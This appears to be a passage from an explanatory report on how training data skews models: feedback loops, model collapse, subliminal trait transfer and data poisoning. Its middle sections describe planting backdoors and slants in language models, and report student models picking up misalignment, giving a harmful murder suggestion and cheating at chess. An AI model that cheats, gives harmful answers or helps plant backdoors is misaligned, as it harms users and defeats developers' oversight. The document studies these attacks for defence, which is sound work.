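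### Predictions that decide what gets recorded

A skew can also grow after training, when a model's decisions affect the next dataset. Predictive policing, in which software uses past records to direct patrols, is the standard example. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published algorithm of this kind on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that people used drugs at similar rates across the city, but the police had recorded most drug crime in poorer and largely non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols back there, targeting Black people at about twice the rate of white people. When Lum and Isaac simulated additional recorded crime wherever the patrols went, the predictions for those areas rose further.

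In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues compared the loop to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district, say North or South. Every morning the software draws a ball, puts it back, and sends a patrol to the district matching its colour. If the patrol finds a crime, the software adds a ball of the same colour.

Suppose the districts have equal crime, but past patrols have left 60 records from North and 40 from South. A patrol finds a crime half the time in either place. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go north and find 30 crimes, and 40 go south and find 20. The urn now holds 90 balls from North and 60 from South, which is still 60% and 40%. More data has not corrected the skew, and to an observer it would seem to confirm it. (In a single city, chance would push the share up or down before it settled, so 60% is an average.)

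When crime rates differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. Suppose the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, and patrols find a crime 60% of the time in North and 40% in South. Patrolling in proportion to crime would give North 60% of the patrols. But each patrol in North is more likely to find a crime, and those finds send more patrols there, so North's share keeps rising towards 100%. The table shows North's share of the records, using average results and updating the patrols after every hundred.

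| Patrols so far | Equal crime | More crime in North | Equal crime, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% | 58% |
| 500 | 60% | 61% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 65% | 53% |

The last column shows Ensign and colleagues' correction, which adds a find to the urn with a probability equal to the other district's share of the balls. At the start, this is 40% for a find in North and 60% for one in South, so the first 100 patrols add 60 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12 balls for North and 40 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12 for South. Frequent visits no longer give a district an advantage, and the old skew fades as new records accumulate. When the districts have unequal crime, the corrected urn settles at North's true share of 60%.

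The correction changes only the data, so a city could use it without changing the software. But it assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice and record the same offence in either district. Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, but Ensign and colleagues showed that these reports don't stop it.

### Why rare text disappears first

A similar loop can arise when developers train language models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. The text became less varied and then stopped making sense. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

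Rare material disappears first because each generation of models learns from a finite sample. Suppose one document in 1,000 is in a certain dialect, and each model learns from 1,000 documents that its predecessor wrote. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Once a sample lacks the dialect, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. If each model otherwise reproduces the shares in its sample perfectly, the chance that the dialect has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. For a dialect ten times as common, these chances are about 4% and 18%.

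Sampling settings can speed this up. Developers often set a model to favour its more probable words, which makes its output more reliable. One common setting squares the probabilities and rescales them. If one phrasing has a probability of 10% and the alternative 90%, the first then appears 1.2% of the time (0.01 out of 0.82). The setting always favours the more probable phrasing, whereas chance variation in sampling can favour either.

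Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this kind of collapse depends on throwing the old data away. In a simple mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's output replaces the previous data. If the output is added to the original human data and all earlier output, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's. Their experiments with language and image models gave similar results. Shumailov and colleagues had found that keeping 10% of the original data in each round prevented much of the damage.

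The reply is convincing about general collapse, since developers rarely discard all their human text, but it is less reassuring about rare groups. If 100 of the 1,000 documents in each generation are freshly drawn human ones, the dialect can always return, but those 100 will include it only about once in ten generations. A limit on average error does not prevent the dialect from disappearing in between, because a rare dialect hardly affects the average.

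### A preference hidden in numbers

Synthetic data can also pass on a trait that the text never mentions. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (preprint 2025, published in *Nature* 2026). They took two copies of the same language model and instructed one, the teacher, to love owls. They then asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384, and filtered out any answer that departed from a strict numerical format. They fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about owls, and asked it about its favourite animal in many different ways.

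*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, a student trained on the teacher's number lists named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The control was needed because training on thousands of number lists might itself have changed which animals a model names.

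Students also picked up more harmful traits. One teacher had become misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend, after training on computer code with security flaws. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from a student's reply to someone fed up with a husband. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct and harmless reasoning. That student also became misaligned, while the controls did not.

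Cloud and colleagues then checked whether the filter had missed something. They asked language models to find the trait in the data, put examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. The best evidence against a hidden reference to owls is that the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, since any capable model should have been able to pick up such a reference. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano influenced another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, another company's model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had built both from the same earlier version.

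### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model starts from the same parameters as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher overall, whatever those outputs are about.

A toy model with two adjustable numbers, u and v, shows the idea. Its preference score for owls is 3u + v, and the number it outputs is u + 2v. Teacher and student both start with u and v at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves u and v in the direction that raises 3u + v fastest, to u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. This raises the teacher's preference score to 1.0 and, as a side effect, the number it outputs to 0.5.

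The student is trained only on the 0.5. One small step in the direction that raises u + 2v fastest takes it to u = 0.05 and v = 0.10. Its output is now 0.25, and its liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.25, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

The same thing happens with any number of adjustable values. Let d be the teacher's change and g the direction that raises the imitated output fastest. The gap the student sees is approximately g · d, the overlap between the two, so its step is a small positive multiple η of (g · d)g. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

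η × (g · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, but only if the two share a starting point. In a model with a different starting point, liking for owls might be 3u − 2v, and the same step would lower it by 0.05. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a matrix version of the square for a network that recognises handwritten digits.

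The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the theorem's conclusion holds over many steps. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student began with the same starting weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing gives 10%. Kitkana and Arora also measured the overlap at each step between copying the spare outputs and learning digits, which was tiny on average but positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from every step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits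 fell to 10%.

### What carries the trait in language models

Researchers disagree about how the transfer works in language models, which are far more complicated than a digit network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of it to a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour in one direction. The instruction to love an animal acts much like such a vector, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers installs a similar one in the student. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Preferences also failed to transfer for animals where the vector had no effect, such as raccoons and giraffes.

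This also suggests why the base model matters. Adding an "owl" vector to a model makes it talk about owls and also shifts its choice of digits in arbitrary ways that depend on its internal structure. The filter removes the talk of owls but leaves the shifts in the digits. The student can most easily reproduce those shifts by acquiring the same vector, which also brings the liking for owls. In a model with a different internal structure, those digits have no particular connection to owls. In a related account, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network and notes that shuffling the numbers in each answer destroys the signal.

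The effect can weaken or disappear when the training method or the wording of the prompt changes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model, as Blank and colleagues also found. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt included the standard opening instruction from its training, but in only 12.9% without it. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

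Calling the effect an "artifact" may understate its importance, since many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. OpenAI has not published how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1, which showed the strongest transfer. Transfer may not always require a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

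It is also unclear how much of a trait the student acquires. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had picked up the subject of cats but mostly not the attitude. The teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

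More complex behaviour can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in text and then had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single steering vector they found reached only 48.8%, so Blank and colleagues' explanation seems incomplete. Another teacher had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. This teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. A third student tried to cheat at chess in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

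In the chess experiment and the main backdoor experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words, which contain more information than the finished text. When the student learned from text alone, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. That makes accidental transfer of such behaviour from ordinary web text less likely, though a company that trains one of its models on another has access to the probabilities.

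A student can pick up a teacher's trait without training on the teacher's writing. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained only on their own answers, scored by a judge model with a hidden trait, and still picked up the trait. When the researchers removed the differences between judges' scores, the transfer stopped. Reward models score answers in much the same way, so a judge's bias might spread through its scores on unrelated subjects.

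### What reading the data can't establish

Inspecting data can still catch slurs, false statements and wrong labels, but these experiments undermine the belief that data is safe to train on if nothing objectionable appears in it. The hidden signal depends on how the numbers relate to a particular model, so the same list can be harmless to one student and change another, and a reader can't tell which from the list alone. Cloud and colleagues conclude that filtering may be insufficient even in principle, and recommend that safety evaluations examine "not just behavior, but the origins of models and training data", as Live Science reports.

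How much this matters depends on how developers use the data. In most of these experiments, a student model learned from the output of a single teacher that shared its base model. Pretraining on web text from millions of sources is very different. Training a company's next model on the output of its current one is much closer to the experiments, and could pass on a preference or prejudice without anyone intending it. Researchers have also deliberately passed on social biases through synthetic data.

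In such cases, a record of which model wrote the data, and of that model's instructions and training, would reveal risks that the text does not. Developers can also examine the student. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's internal numbers with those of the original model and converted the difference into the words it made more likely. They identified the hidden trait in nearly every student this way, without access to the training data.

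## Poisoning experiments: how planted data changes a model

Someone who wants to bias a model can cause any of the distortions described so far by mislabelling loans, deleting records or adding text. A wrong label has the same effect on training whether someone entered it by mistake or on purpose. But a saboteur can choose which records to change, and so usually needs to change fewer of them than accidental errors would affect to cause the same distortion.

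Researchers studied data poisoning long before today's language models existed. In 2006 one team fed misleading network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008 another team poisoned a spam filter with spam containing many words from ordinary email, so the filter began to block ordinary email too.

### What attackers can change, know and want

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker controls, knows and wants. An attacker who controls labels could record a repaid loan as a default. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies records that somebody else labels, as when a security firm labels files submitted by strangers. People who took out loans in order to default on them would be making a clean-label attack on the lender's model. Their records would be labeled correctly, but the data would still have been tampered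 with. Someone who poisons a language model's pretraining data writes whole documents, and so controls both the text and the next words that serve as its labels.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system but may be able to send it questions. A gray-box attack falls in between, and the attacker may, for example, have data similar to the training data. White-box experiments show how bad an attack could get, while NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers sometimes use "black-box" for attacks that NIST's definition would make gray-box, because the attacker has data from the same source as the developer.

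| Goal | NIST's term | What it might look like in lending |
|---|---|---|
| General failure | Availability poisoning | The model makes so many mistakes that the lender stops using it |
| A change in a few chosen cases | Targeted poisoning | One particular applicant gets a loan |
| Harm to one subgroup | Subpopulation poisoning | The model refuses everyone in group B |
| Behaviour that appears only with a trigger | Backdoor poisoning | Anyone whose application contains a certain phrase gets a loan |
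| A slanted opinion | Integrity violation | A chatbot recommends one bank over its competitors |

"Integrity violation" is NIST's broad term for an attack that makes a system produce what the attacker wants, so it covers targeted, subpopulation and backdoor poisoning. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker must first plant the data and later put the trigger into an input. Subpopulation poisoning needs no second step, because it harms people who use the system normally.

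### The loan example under attack

In the earlier example of label bias, the learner refused everyone in group B once random errors had turned 58 of the group's 200 repaid loans (about 29%) into recorded defaults. An attacker who chooses which records to change needs only 41 for the same result, or 2.6% of the 1,600 in the dataset.

The learner lends to people in B with strong files because 140 of them repaid and 60 defaulted. If the attacker records 41 of those repaid loans as defaults, the counts become 99 repaid and 101 defaulted. About 17 of the 58 random errors have no effect, because 30% of B's repaid loans belong to people with weak files, whom the learner already refuses.

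| Labels in group B | Labels changed | Strong files, repaid and defaulted | Recorded repayment rate in B | Decision on strong files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 140 and 60 | 50% | Lend |
| Random errors | 58 | About 99 and 101 | 36% | Refuse |
| Chosen errors | 41 | 99 and 101 | 40% | Refuse |

The deliberate version is also less visible in the data, since it lowers B's recorded repayment rate by 10 points instead of 14. As in the accidental version, the model is right about only half of group B, which lowers its overall accuracy from 70% to 65%.

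The number of records an attacker needs depends on which changes they can make. Someone who can only add records would have to invent 81 defaulters with strong files in B, and someone who can only delete records would have to remove 81 repaid loans. Changing a label from repaid to defaulted removes a repaid loan and adds a default, so it takes about half as many records. To make the learner refuse everyone in group A, the attacker would have to change 121 labels, because A has three times as many people as B. Small groups therefore take fewer changes to attack, just as they are more exposed to accidental errors.

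### One optimization problem inside another

Researchers describe poisoning as two nested problems. The developer looks for the model that best fits the training data, and the attacker looks for the planted data that will lead the developer to the worst model. In symbols, the attacker chooses planted data P to

maximise G(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the genuine data, P is the planted data, and D ∪ P is the two combined. The model's adjustable numbers are θ, their values after training are θ*, and the model's error in training is L. G measures the attacker's success. The attacker faces limits, such as a maximum number of planted records or a requirement that each one contain plausible values. If the attacker alters records instead of adding them, the altered dataset replaces D ∪ P.

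In the loan example, θ consists of four decisions, one for each combination of group and file, and L is the number of borrowers the model misclassifies. If the attacker wants unequal treatment, G could be the difference between the model's acceptance rates for A and B. The attacker can solve both problems by counting.

With a real model, testing each possible P would mean training the model again. Researchers therefore often estimate how a small change in a planted record would affect the result:

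change in G = (change in G per change in θ*) × (change in θ* per change in P)

Attackers can then improve the planted data in small steps, but this fails if G changes in jumps. In the loan example, the first 40 changed labels leave the acceptance gap at zero and the 41st raises it to 50 points, so an attacker who changed one label at a time would see no progress until the 41st. Attackers who use this method need a measure that rises gradually as the model approaches the unfair decision.

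### Attacks aimed at unfairness

Most early work on poisoning tried to make models less accurate. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, adapted the nested problem to make them less fair. They measured fairness as a ratio:

share of the unprivileged group that gets the good outcome / share of the privileged group that gets it

A ratio of 1 satisfies demographic parity, and by a common American rule of thumb, anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. In the loan example, the 41 changed labels lower the ratio from 1 to 0. Solans and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the ratio as the attacker's goal.

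The first attacks targeted models trained on synthetic datasets of 2,000 records, which varied in how far apart the two groups were to begin with. The attacks widened the gap in every setting and did the most damage where the groups already differed most. Accuracy fell only moderately. The gap widened mainly because the models wrongly gave the good outcome to more members of the privileged group. The unprivileged group had slightly fewer wrongful refusals than before.

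Solans and colleagues then used records of 6,167 defendants from COMPAS, the Florida data behind the dispute over risk scores. The attacks increased both wrongful good outcomes for the privileged group and wrongful bad outcomes for the unprivileged one. A white-box attack grew steadily more harmful as more records were planted. An attack by someone who had only similar data also worked, but its effects became erratic once the planted share passed about 20%, and accuracy then fell enough for a developer to notice. The planted records were designed against logistic regression but also affected several other types of model, though they had less effect on decision trees and random forests. An ordinary attack on accuracy had far less effect on fairness.

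Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, found the same difference between attacks on accuracy and attacks on fairness. They used three datasets, on credit, reoffending and drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. One of their attacks had an adjustable goal:

attacker's goal = prediction error + λ × link between gender and the model's score

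With a small λ, this is nearly an ordinary attack on accuracy, and a larger λ shifts the damage towards fairness. A simpler attack added invented records that resembled real people of the same gender but had the opposite label, much like adding defaulters with strong files to group B. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the adjustable attack widened the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity the most. The simpler attack was faster and tended to reduce accuracy less, which would make it harder to notice.

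Someone might plant bias in a model for either of two reasons. An applicant might profit from a biased credit model. An opponent of a government agency might want to discredit the agency's software by making it look unfair, and would therefore want people to discover the bias.

These two studies show that unfairness can be a separate target, but they provide little evidence of how easy it would be to attack a large system, because the models were simple, the datasets were small, and the planted share was large. Mehrabi and colleagues' tests included one with a tenth as many planted records as genuine ones and another with equal numbers.

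### Harm to one subgroup

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, needed much less planted data because they tried to harm only a small part of the population. Their attacker could add records but not change existing ones, and had similar data but never saw the training set. As *Fragile Giants* (2024) puts the aim of such attacks, the model should become less accurate for the subpopulation without changing its predictions for anyone else. Jagielski and colleagues measured these two effects separately:

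target damage = error rate in the group after the attack − error rate before

collateral damage = error rate outside the group after the attack − error rate before

The 41 changed labels raise the error rate for group B borrowers with strong files from 30% to 70%. Target damage is 40 percentage points, and collateral damage is zero.

The experiments covered pictures, faces, film reviews and census records. In the experiment on small pictures of objects and animals, adding 126 planted pictures to 25,000 genuine training pictures, an increase of about 0.5%, produced an error rate of 74% in one group of similar pictures. Accuracy on the rest stayed about the same. When a model classified faces as male or female, 29 planted pictures increased the error by 50% in one group.

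The results for the Adult dataset, American census records used to predict income, are the most relevant to fairness research. Jagielski and colleagues divided people by education, race and gender, kept groups of 10 to 100 records, and attacked each group with mislabelled records. The table shows the rise in error rate, in percentage points, for the most affected groups.

| Planted records | Worst-hit group | Average of the five worst-hit | Average of the ten worst-hit |
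|---|---|---|---|
| Half the size of the group | 31 | 14 | 10 |
| Equal to the group | 47 | 21 | 15 |
| Twice the size of the group | 25 | 20 | 16 |

The first column of results exaggerates the danger, because it reports whichever group turned out worst. The figure also falls from 47 to 25 points when the attacker doubles the planted data, probably because estimates for such small groups are noisy. The averages for the ten worst-hit groups are steadier but still cover only the most vulnerable. Even so, a rise of 15 points would be serious for those people, and errors in a group of at most 100 people would hardly affect the overall accuracy of a model trained on tens of thousands of records.

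Some groups are easier to attack than others. Jagielski and colleagues also clustered similar pictures by computer, using either the raw pixels or the internal numbers of a trained network. Error in the five worst-hit clusters rose by an average of 19 points when the clusters were based on pixels and 33 points when they were based on the network's last internal layer. A group is apparently easier to harm separately if the model already represents it as distinct. The loan learner is an extreme case because it decides about each combination of group and file separately. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, models that make such local decisions are inherently vulnerable.

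An attacker can also target a group that the law doesn't protect, such as a cluster of people with an unusual mix of jobs, addresses and spending habits. Nobody would think to check the model's accuracy for such a group.

### The 250-document study

All these attacks need more planted data as the group they target grows. Researchers made a similar assumption about language models and tested attackers who controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%, which would be a huge amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters.

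The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training text. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

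The documents planted a backdoor meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that this behaviour is easy to measure and appears as soon as pretraining ends. Many behaviours that do more harm, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the writing had clearly deteriorated.

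With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor did not work at any size with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who controlled 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have had about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

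The larger models were no more resistant. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the two largest. The backdoor also appeared after the models had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

Two further experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In one, Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples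 with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

The fine-tuning result matters because complying with harmful requests is more worrying than writing gibberish. But the study did not test whether that behaviour, if planted in pretraining, would survive the fine-tuning that commercial models go through, which might remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues gave the German-switching model more clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Anthropic notes that the finding may not hold for models with more than 13 billion parameters.

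The low number may be less useful to attackers than it seems. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has been getting any text into a company's training data, and that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could just make the page longer.

### How much data a broad slant needs

A backdoor probably takes few documents to plant because its trigger almost never occurs in genuine text, so the clean data contains nothing that contradicts the planted documents. The fact that 250 documents can plant a backdoor does not show that 250 can change a language model's opinion on whatever subject an attacker chooses.

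Suppose an attacker adds ten repaid loans to the loan example, all from people in group B with weak files, and gives them a mark that no genuine record has. If the learner treats the mark as one more feature, it will lend to anyone in B with a weak file whose application has the mark. Another million genuine loans would make no difference, because none of them has the mark. But to make the learner refuse everyone in B, the attacker has to change enough labels to outweigh the genuine records. That takes 41 changed labels in the original dataset, and would take 401 in one ten times as large with the same proportions.

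A slant on a much-discussed subject is more like the second attack. Suppose a model simply learned the balance of opinion in its training text, and a million documents discussed a politician, half of them favourably. To raise the favourable share to 60%, an attacker would have to add 250,000 favourable documents. If only 1,000 documents discussed the politician, 250 would be enough. Real models don't just count opinions, so these figures are only an illustration. But they suggest that the number of documents needed to plant a slant depends on how much genuine text there is about the subject, which the gibberish experiment could not test. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data.

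Planting a slant may take less poisoned data during fine-tuning, where there is less genuine data to outweigh. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Alexander Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative, which is close to a narrow opinion.

More recent experiments have dropped triggers. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tried to make models insert chosen content, such as a year or the name of a country, whenever the models did one kind of task. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, on 10 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. They varied the type of content, whether it was one fixed word or any word from a category, and how often it appeared in each example.

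In the main test, which asked for poems, the models inserted the planted content 38.8% of the time on average. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% with the combination that affected them most. The average is a better guide to a typical attack, although a determined attacker would look for the most effective combination. On unrelated tasks, the planted content appeared about 0.5% of the time. Scores on standard tests of ability changed by about one percentage point, so a developer who checked only those scores would probably miss the attack.

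Larger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable. The average success rate was 26% for the least affected model, which had 7 billion parameters, compared with 52% for one with 14 billion and 48% for the largest. Answer length mattered more. Sun and colleagues found that success fell from 34% for texts of 100 words to 12% for texts of 1,000. Repeating the content five times in each poisoned example roughly doubled the success rate.

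In these attacks, the 10 poisoned examples were also the only poetry in the fine-tuning set, because the 1,000 ordinary examples came from other tasks. Adding several hundred ordinary poems might have diluted the effect. Mentioning a country in a poem is also very different from expressing an opinion about it.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, came closer to planting a broad slant. They used subliminal learning to pass on stereotypes about race, religion, gender and poverty through innocuous-looking text. On questions whose only correct answer was "unknown", fine-tuning on creative writing raised bias scores by an average of 25.2, 19.5 and 16.4 points in three model families, on a scale with a maximum of 100. Code had a weaker effect and mathematics had none. The effect was stronger when the text came from the same model family as the model being fine-tuned.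 All the fine-tuning text came from a biased source, so the experiment can't show how much of it would be enough to bias a model when mixed with other data.

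## Deliberate bias in practice: propaganda, protest and choices by developers

Governments, artists, protesters and AI companies all have reasons to influence what language models write, and some openly try. But in many reported cases, nobody changed a model's training data.

A chatbot can pick up a false claim during training or from a web page retrieved just before it answers. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the second process, called retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches the web for documents that match the question, adds them to the prompt, and instructs the model to base its answer on them. Someone who plants text where the search will find it can bias the answer without changing the model.

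In the loan example, an attacker who changes 41 labels makes the lender refuse everyone in group B, and the effect lasts until someone corrects the data and retrains the model. A forged payslip affects only the application it is in, and the lender can discard it. When a chatbot retrieves a planted web page, the page works like the forged payslip. It can take effect quickly, and one page may be enough if no other page covers the subject, but the search company can remove it.

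In 2026, members of a Reddit community about poisoning AI posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim for a time. Pretraining usually ends months before a model's release, so the claim almost certainly reached the summary through retrieval.

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and meant to learn from conversation. Users sent it racist and antisemitic messages, it began posting similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of its worst posts involved no learning, because users had discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to.

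### How much planted text reaches training

Getting text into a training set is harder, because a crawler has to collect the page and the developer's filters have to keep it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites would get through. They used stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and posted nothing on live sites. They replaced existing comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the tools and filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

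Their estimate multiplies three chances:

P(planted text enters the corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. The software that extracts a page's main text captured 71.9% of the planted comments. Of those pages, 28.8% passed general rules, such as those on length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed as English, and 47.1% of those scored high enough for quality, so 5.5% passed all the filters. The overall chance is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

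The filters did not specifically remove the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text.

They point out that 0.13% of the crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that figure. They calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to plant 250 documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the earlier experiments. They consider this feasible with automation. The true success rate could be lower, because stored pages don't show whether a website blocks automated comments, and it could differ for companies with other crawlers and filters.

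Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but this route failed because the text did not appear in the plain text that the crawling tools produced.

Graf and colleagues then tested how planted comments affect a model. The comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on data that included small shares of these comments, then fine-tuned them on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate, in percentage points, over a model trained without planted comments.

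| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.1% planted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the smallest share of planted text affected larger models more, probably because they trained on more text. At the same share, the largest model trained on 20 times as much planted text as the smallest model. This explanation would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

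Fine-tuning removed most of the slant, and more of it in the larger models. The largest model kept less than 3 of the 19 points it had gained from the highest share. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a difference that small could be due to chance. The trend is mildly reassuring about commercial models, which are far larger, but nobody has tested whether it continues at that size.

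### The Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to plant text for language models is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the sites as collecting material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, and The Decoder reported fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. This low traffic is one reason to suspect that the articles are meant for machines.

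Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, questioned ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, identified them as false in 48%, and were inconclusive in the rest. News reports often cited the 33% as a sign that Russia had corrupted the models.

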